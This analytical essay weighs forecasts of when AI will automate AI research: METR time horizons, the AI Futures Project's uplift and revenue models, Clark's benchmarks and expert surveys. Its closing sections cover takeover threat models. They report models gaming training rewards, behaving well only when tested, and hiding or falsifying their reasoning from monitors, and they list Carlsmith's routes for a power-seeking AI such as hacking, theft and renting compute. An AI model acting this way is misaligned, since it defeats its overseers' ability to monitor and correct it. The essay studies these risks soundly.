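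Karnofsky expects companies to make such estimates. He imagines one saying that it expects models with the dangerous ability "in N years" and staffing its security team accordingly, and he quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Shah and colleagues also write that developers can use forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold to prepare safeguards. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to start work on a safeguard before there is clear evidence of the ability that makes it necessary.

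In principle, a company strictly committed to pausing until the safeguard was ready wouldn't need the forecast. But Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company abandon them if a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model. A company that might use that clause can't count on having time to finish the safeguard.

Warning times could also shrink. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort, but they don't assume that this growth is slow in calendar time. If AI takes over much of the research, a company might see the same series of warning signs with only weeks between them. Hiring security staff and rebuilding data centers probably won't speed up as much.

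Still, this forecast is much more modest than one that names a year for the end of human control. It concerns one testable ability, often only a few models ahead, and the company can update it whenever it tests a new model. A range is enough, since the company can plan for its earliest date. Lead time is therefore a good reason for companies to forecast, but not to choose a single year.

People may also ignore a trigger when its condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for pausing AI development that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since met or nearly met all of them, and the post calls for companies to pause now. Choosing the conditions in hindsight is a little unfair, and nobody had promised to act on them. But Sarma and colleagues make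 a similar observation about real milestones. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that indicators should prompt a fresh assessment rather than an automatic response. This is more flexible, but it gives up the main advantage of committing in advance, which is not having to win the argument again when a company has an expensive new model ready to sell.

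### Dates as hype

Other critics think that the dates mislead people. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, develops this argument most fully in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The paper defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about a transformed civilization, set so far into an undefined future that nobody can check it now. Hype about a product collapses when the product disappoints, but deep hype can last much longer because AGI has no agreed definition, settled use or fixed date.

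The date matters here because it can make AGI seem both near and far away. If AGI seems imminent, investors feel pressure to move quickly and governments feel pressure not to interfere. If it may still be decades off, nobody can hold its promoters to account. Belsunces Gonçalves lists predictions by company leaders, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and Altman's remark in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to five, that covers 2030 to 2038. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks such shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies.

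The list doesn't establish this, though it may well be true. It mixes several speakers, so much of the variation is between people. Belsunces Gonçalves also doesn't compare the dates with the companies' funding rounds. Legg's forecast, made 17 years before the date it names, is hard to explain as a response to either. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible and almost entirely speculative, a view that was disputed in 2025 and is harder to defend now that OpenAI has announced an automated research intern.

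The critique of deep hype applies best to vague promises. Critics can check a forecast that names an event, a year and a probability, whereas deep hype is supposed to be hard to check. Such a forecast becomes deep hype if its author keeps replacing expired dates with new ones and never explains what went wrong.

Two more recent critics responded to the warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one such wave of alarm a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Sinha thinks that talk of superintelligent machines escaping control, like utopian talk about them, misdirects public concern and distorts lawmaking. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that the forecasts are wrong because nobody knows how to build superintelligence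 and enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Sinha's objection could hold even if the forecasts were right, because a correct forecast can draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

A speaker's motives don't show that a forecast is false. An AI company's chief executive has good financial reasons to say that AGI is close, and would have the same reasons if it were close. But the motive does reduce the weight that the statement deserves on its own. If someone would say "2028" whatever they believed, we learn nothing from hearing them say it, and we have to look at their reasoning or at forecasts by people with less to gain. Some of those people, including Kokotajlo, also give early dates.

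A date given in good faith can also do harm by helping to bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the whole industry worked to keep. They think shared dates could help coordinate safety research in the same way. But optimistic forecasts also attract money and talent to AI development, which may speed it up.

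### AI as normal technology

Narayanan, who leads an AI evaluation team at Princeton University, and Kapoor first set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of their view as a claim about cause and effect. Before a more capable model has its effects, it has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to shape the result. They therefore expect slow effects even if abilities keep improving quickly, and would concentrate more on how people deploy AI than on how fast companies develop it.

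Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They had no concrete answer for 2035 or 2045, which the team considered a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the social effects of technology depend on political choices and are much harder to predict than the technology. They cite Kokotajlo's own 2021 forecast, which they found eerily accurate about AI itself. Its predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. They want policymakers to build resilience, the capacity to respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

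They also think that planning for an early superintelligence could do damage. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, because AI would then bring the usual problems of powerful technologies, such as inequality. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their view also implies that even if superintelligence does come eventually, whatever people do about it today will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong target. That seems too strong. Better security for model weights, for example, would help against thieves now and in most possible futures.

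A more serious difficulty is that some dangers can arise before AI is sold or widely used. Sarma and colleagues observe that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. And if AI began to improve itself inside a company, slow adoption elsewhere might offer little protection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* treats this as the biggest disagreement between the two groups. Kokotajlo's team expects a self-improvement loop to produce models for which any list of things AI can't do is irrelevant, but even they give a range of 2 to 10 years for when the loop will begin, rather than a single date.

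The two groups agree on a fair amount, though they have not settled the date. In November 2025 they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and colleagues support transparency from AI developers, independent audits and making governments better able to track AI progress. They also want to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

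Narayanan has since given self-improvement a larger place in the argument. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their view would hold even if AI could improve itself, because the real limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and said people should take that possibility seriously. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

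In a note about Anthropic's measurements of its own automation, Narayanan expects people to keep doing the hard-to-define work between the tasks that AI takes over, and thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in charge. He thinks that could fail under full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, which he considers a better target for regulation than limits on computing power or definitions of superintelligence. A rule against full recursive self-improvement wouldn't need to include a date, but lawmakers would have to pass it before any company got that far, so they would still need some idea of how long they had.

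## How a year is calculated and how far to trust it

Nobody has a method for calculating the year people will lose control of AI. Forecasters instead calculate when AI will gain a particular capability, usually automating coding or AI research, and then argue about what would follow. Some extend a trend in what AI can do or in what customers pay for it. Others survey experts or make their own judgment from test results. The AI Futures Project published one of the most detailed of these calculations in August 2026. Twelve weeks later, its researchers concluded that events were moving faster than the calculation had predicted.

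### Extending the time-horizon trend

Many trend forecasts since 2025 have relied on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and an AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for any length of task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

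An AI with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some tasks that take a person two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR is comparing the AI with a new hire rather than with someone who knows the code.

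The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

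To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo at first required an 80% time horizon of three years for an automated coder, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April 2026 he cut that to one year after being impressed by a new Anthropic model, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At the four-month doubling time he was using, a threshold one-third as long brings the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months. He based the change on his opinion of a model, and no measurement could have established the right threshold.

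That is one of two reasons why the group now trusts time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, which can greatly change the predicted year.

The second problem was central to the best-known attack on the calculations behind *AI 2027*. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model and its code. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, and infinitely many take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether today's AI can manage ten-second tasks or ten-hour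 ones. titotal argued that the team had given little reason to expect such a curve, and found places where the written description didn't match the code. Lifland accepted some of the errors and the team corrected them, but he didn't agree that they made the forecast useless. The group released a new model that December.

Later data partly support both sides. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a finite date. But the doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four, which is the sort of acceleration that *AI 2027* predicted. This fall doesn't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking by a fixed percentage, and if a model assumes it will, the year it produces depends heavily on that assumption.

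The doubling time holds up quite well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shift equals a little over four months of growth. METR (2026) found in March that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which equals less than a month of growth.

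Equal steps along the trend are not equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks get barely any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early progress may have taken little improvement in ability. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line on METR's scale, which is mildly reassuring about the estimates for today's models.

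A weaker point is the small number of long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update was partly meant to fix that.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of these corrections. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its writer had earlier expected a factor of about 4. On a random selection of work inside AI companies, the horizon is perhaps a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the current rate, so a forecaster who extrapolates from easily checked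 tasks will get a date more than a year earlier than one who uses METR's.

METR's November tests suggest that this difference matters for automating research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on checkable work is good evidence that AI will soon do most coding, but weaker evidence about whether it can choose what to research.

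### The August 2026 uplift model

For these reasons the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means that they get through their coding twice as fast. Since an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, the simple version of the model tracks uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

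months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The part that AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, uplift reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, and passes 20x in May 2028.

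The table changes one input at a time, using other figures that the group mentions.

| What changes | Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| Higher target | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift from a staff survey | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
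| Present uplift from an experiment, higher result | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift from an experiment, lower result | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

The most favorable of these figures together give May 2027, and the least favorable give August 2030. Raising the target from 20x to 32x has little effect on the date because it adds less than one doubling. The date is most sensitive to present uplift when that uplift is small. Changing it from 1.04x to 1.2x moves the date by almost a year, because 0.2 is five times 0.04.

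Uplift is also hardest to measure in that range. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The ten who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Taking 4% less time is an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.96, or 1.04x, which is where Kokotajlo's rough lower bound comes from.

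METR doesn't trust these results and thinks they probably understate the true effect. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for that reason. The confidence intervals for both groups also include an uplift of exactly 1x, meaning no speedup. At that value, the formula would divide by zero and give no date.

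The higher figures come from AI company staff, who may well overestimate. In surveys, Anthropic employees estimated coding uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. The part added by AI had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that uplift was growing more slowly.

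The forecasters argue that a steady bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. That is true if employees always exaggerate the part AI adds by the same factor, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The first figure is a median from people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and considered it little evidence about the level of risk. People can even get the direction wrong, as the developers in the early 2025 experiment did when they believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had actually slowed them down.

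It is also unclear why a 20x uplift would make human engineers unnecessary. A commenter on the August post asked how a speedup of any size could show that AI can work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly, and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The work takes a twentieth of the time, so uplift is 20x, but a company that dismissed its engineers would finish nothing. The full AI Futures Model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually learns to do every coding task, an assumption that may well be right but that the formula can't show to be true. In the median case, the model reaches an automated coder at 32x.

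Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Stating the assumption makes the forecast clearer, but the date is no longer a direct estimate of when the event will happen. If someone gives even odds of an automated coder by May 2028 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the overall chance by May 2028 is 40%. People who use the forecast for planning have to make this adjustment themselves, and press coverage is unlikely to include it.

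### Revenue, and three methods that agreed

The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The best models scored 161 in August and were gaining about 15 points a year. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder, then calculate when the trend reaches that amount.

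The calculated year depends heavily on that guess. If the target is 20 times present revenue, the company reaches it in 16 months at tenfold annual growth and in 22 months at fivefold growth. If the target is 100 times present revenue, the figures are 24 and 34 months. These targets are invented, but the growth rates are based on Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold a year for several years, and on the forecasters' median of five to seven times, which reflected their expectation that growth would slow.

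Recent growth in AI revenue is hard to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so some of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly, however good the model was at coding.

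Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave "basically the same answer", which made him somewhat more confident. His fourth check was *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared measurable progress with the AI 2027 scenario and put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become 28, which puts an automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would be early 2028.

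This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, including the thresholds, which nobody can measure. They write that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing the inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The methods also share projections of computing power and software progress, so a mistake in those projections would move all three dates together.

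The forecasters then adjust the model's answer by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. These adjustments are sensible, and they make even the most mathematical of these forecasts partly a judgment.

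### What METR found at Anthropic

An early test of the August model came from a METR team, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

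That estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

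In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a stronger milestone than an automated coder. It means an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

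They reached that view in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. Extending staff-reported uplift, the method closest to the August formula, gives mid-2028. The forecasters also filtered the full model's simulated futures to keep only those that matched METR's estimate, and half of those reached the milestone by February 2027.

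The February date deserves the most caution. If fewer than 4% of a model's simulations match what happened, those simulations come from the edge of what its designers thought possible, and the model may have a flaw that filtering can't fix. When the forecasters also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the predictions moved later. They describe their attempt to explain the error as highly preliminary, and they published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. A surprise this large is still good evidence that the August ranges were too narrow, but it doesn't show whether the new year is right.

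The estimate of overall progress also has to be converted into uplift before it can be used in a formula like August's, and METR researchers do this differently. Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of a researcher's job and the rest hasn't sped up, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. Kwa found that this figure barely depends on how easily coding can substitute for other research work, but that it would drop to around 2x if AI-written code were nearly twice as wordy as human-written code. Kwa also calculated that doubling the overall pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, using a formula from Greenblatt in which progress also depends on computing power.

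*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues for a much higher figure. Progress comes from growth in computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so doubling the overall rate of progress means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that two to three times, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra estimates roughly 10x, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

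If these figures for research labor were also the present coding uplift, and Kokotajlo's other inputs stayed the same, an automated coder would arrive in January 2028 at 3.5x and in April 2027 at 10x, counting from early November 2026. Neither date is a proper forecast, because coding uplift is probably higher than uplift for research as a whole. But the same observation, that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, leads to dates nine months apart only because two careful people modeled research differently.

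All these extrapolations assume that nothing will slow progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks the findings clearly suggest that full automation of AI research will come sooner. Davidson also thinks they rule out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up research. They don't rule out a shortage that takes effect later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

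### Clark's reading of the benchmarks

Jack Clark used no formula to reach his 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The argument is that AI has become good at most of the individual skills that research requires, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* lists the main evidence:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Result Clark cites |
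|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| METR time horizon | Complete long tasks, half the time | About 30 seconds (GPT-3.5) | About 12 hours |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results | – | 95.5% |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in data-science contests | 16.9% | 64.4% |
| Anthropic internal test | Make a small model train faster | 2.9x speedup (May 2025) | 52x (April 2026) |
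| PostTrainBench | Fine-tune a model | – | About half the human score |

The most dramatic public result also has the most serious problem. In February 2026, three months before Clark's essay, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the widely used version of the first test, had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that scores above 90% despite faulty tests may have memorized the particular answers those tests accept, although the two flaws could partly cancel out, since memorization raises scores and faulty tests lower them. If Clark's 93.9% comes from that version, as it appears to, it does little to distinguish a good model from a very good one.

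Removing it weakens the case but doesn't refute it. A rise from 2% to above 90% is probably too large to come from memorization alone, and scores on other tests have also risen. The internal Anthropic result is probably the most relevant to AI research. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program in that test run 4x faster, and the best model averaged a 52x speedup. However, it is easy to check whether a program runs faster, and Redwood Research's estimate suggests that AI is unusually far ahead on work that is easy to check.

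Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, makes the corresponding objection. He expects AI to take over junior researchers' work, but not "research taste and creativity" or the ability to put together a long-term research agenda. Clark accepts that no AI has yet come up with anything like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but describes most AI research as unglamorous engineering that models already do well. METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were useless to its staff supports Bradley. But the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though again on tasks with verifiable answers.

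The benchmarks show that AI has improved very quickly, but the 60% doesn't follow from them. Someone could accept every figure and still say 30% or 80%, depending on how much they think the missing skills matter. Combined with Clark's 30% for the end of 2027, the 60% implies a 43% chance for 2028 alone if 2027 passes without the event (30 out of the remaining 70), and nothing in the table supports 43% over 20%. An insider may know about unreleased models that justify such a number, but readers can't check that, and Clark's company benefits when people believe its technology is advancing quickly.

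### Asking a panel

A panel avoids relying on one person's judgment or interests. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those dates are around 20 years later than Kokotajlo's August date for an automated coder.

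The two forecasts are about different events, and a question's wording can shift the answer by decades. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same achievement, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later.

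Comparing the panel's date with Kokotajlo's date for a similar event helps show how much of the 20-year gap comes from definitions. His top-expert-dominating AI, which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is close to the panel's milestone. It sets a higher standard for each task but allows a few exceptions. In August his median for it was less than two and a half years away, so no later than about the start of 2029, and less than a year after his date for an automated coder. On his view, the definition accounts for less than one year of the gap. But panel members may expect automated coding by 2030 and decades of slower progress in law, management and medicine, in which case the definition explains most of the gap. We can't tell what they think about coding from their answer about all occupations.

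The forecasts also assume different conditions. The panel members were told to assume the event happens this century, which makes their median earlier than if they could answer "never". The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, which also makes its dates earlier. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's work at Anthropic, and some members would presumably give earlier dates now.

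These adjustments probably don't account for the 18 to 21 years between Kokotajlo's date for top-expert-dominating AI and the panel's medians. Most of the remaining gap looks like real disagreement about how quickly success at coding and other checkable work will spread to everything else. The panel's medians show that many informed people, including some with good forecasting records, were not persuaded by the same trends, but they come without an argument about that spread that would show where the trend forecasters go wrong.

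## Whether automated AI research would end human control

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 describe AI taking over AI research, which could happen while a company's staff remained in charge. People would lose control only if progress also sped up, the work became too fast or too difficult for people to check, the AI systems had aims that conflict with ours and the means to act on them, and nobody could stop them or undo the result. There is some evidence on each step, but few people have estimated how likely the later steps are or how long they would take.

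*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower almost all of humanity by 2070. The report first came out in April 2021, long before today's AI agents, so the way it divides the problem has held up better than its estimates.

### Three possible futures

Clark's 60% estimate is only for the first step, fully automated research by the end of 2028. A month later, Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, were more cautious in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They write that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and they describe three possible scenarios.

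In the first future, progress stalls, either because good research judgment doesn't come from larger models or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify. They think we are probably heading into the second future, but give no probability for any of the three. Their timeline dates the last stage "20XX?". Only the third future matches the outcome Clark gives 60%, although the second could be a stage on the way to it.

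Anthropic tested whether AI models could choose the next step in research better than human researchers. Staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time. If the AI judge was right, models were getting better at catching researchers' mistakes but were still well behind good human judgment.

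### Faster progress and weaker checking

The best evidence for the second step is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. How much further the pace can rise depends partly on how much of the work people still do. If human review takes 20% of development time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, development becomes at most five times faster (Amdahl's law). Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

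A company can remove that bottleneck by letting AI do the reviewing, but faster progress could then lead to work that nobody understands. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to the code. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful as an extra check, but a company under pressure from competitors may be tempted to use it as a replacement for human reviewers.

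Clark argues that supervision could fall behind because methods that work today may break when AI systems are much smarter than the people or systems supervising them. Training can accidentally reward cheating, and a model that recognizes a test can behave well during it and differently afterward. If AI systems also start to design their own training, people may no longer understand the process well enough to see what is going wrong.

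Clark adds that small errors could compound. If an alignment method works 99.9% of the time, the chance that it has never failed is about 95% after 50 generations of AI (0.999⁵⁰) and about 61% after 500. If people catch and fix nine out of ten failures, the chance that none has gone unfixed after 500 generations is about 95%. But the 99.9% might not hold, since each generation could be harder to check than the last, and a model that has gone wrong might build a successor that is better at hiding the problem. Clark doesn't say how long a generation would take. At one a month, 500 generations would take almost 42 years.

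AI might also improve supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

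Nobody seems to have seriously estimated how long people would keep understanding AI research after AI took it over. In *AI 2027* they stop understanding it within months, but that is only one fictional scenario.

### Evidence of conflicting aims

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that some internal models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in tests. As models improve, they get better at gaming the rewards used in training, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating earns a higher score. Researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

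These accounts are anonymous and don't include how often the behavior occurred or what the tests involved. They are still good evidence that the companies are already struggling to supervise their models, because many insiders at two rival companies described the same problems. They are weaker evidence about the models' goals. A model that cheats on a coding test is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, but that goal may not extend beyond the test. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, and that some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

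Fixing an AI's visible behavior may not make it safe. Carlsmith points out that penalizing an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. He estimated a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than systems that look attractive but would seek power once deployed. If so, he thought it 65% likely that some of these power-seeking systems would do more than a trillion dollars of damage.

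### Institutions and physical limits

An AI with bad aims still has to gain power. Carlsmith lists ways it might do so, including hacking, earning or stealing money, renting computers, persuading people and taking over automated factories. Each has limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, scientific experiments take time, and large projects are hard to hide. Defenders would have AI too, and an AI that outperformed every individual worker would not necessarily outperform the best organization.

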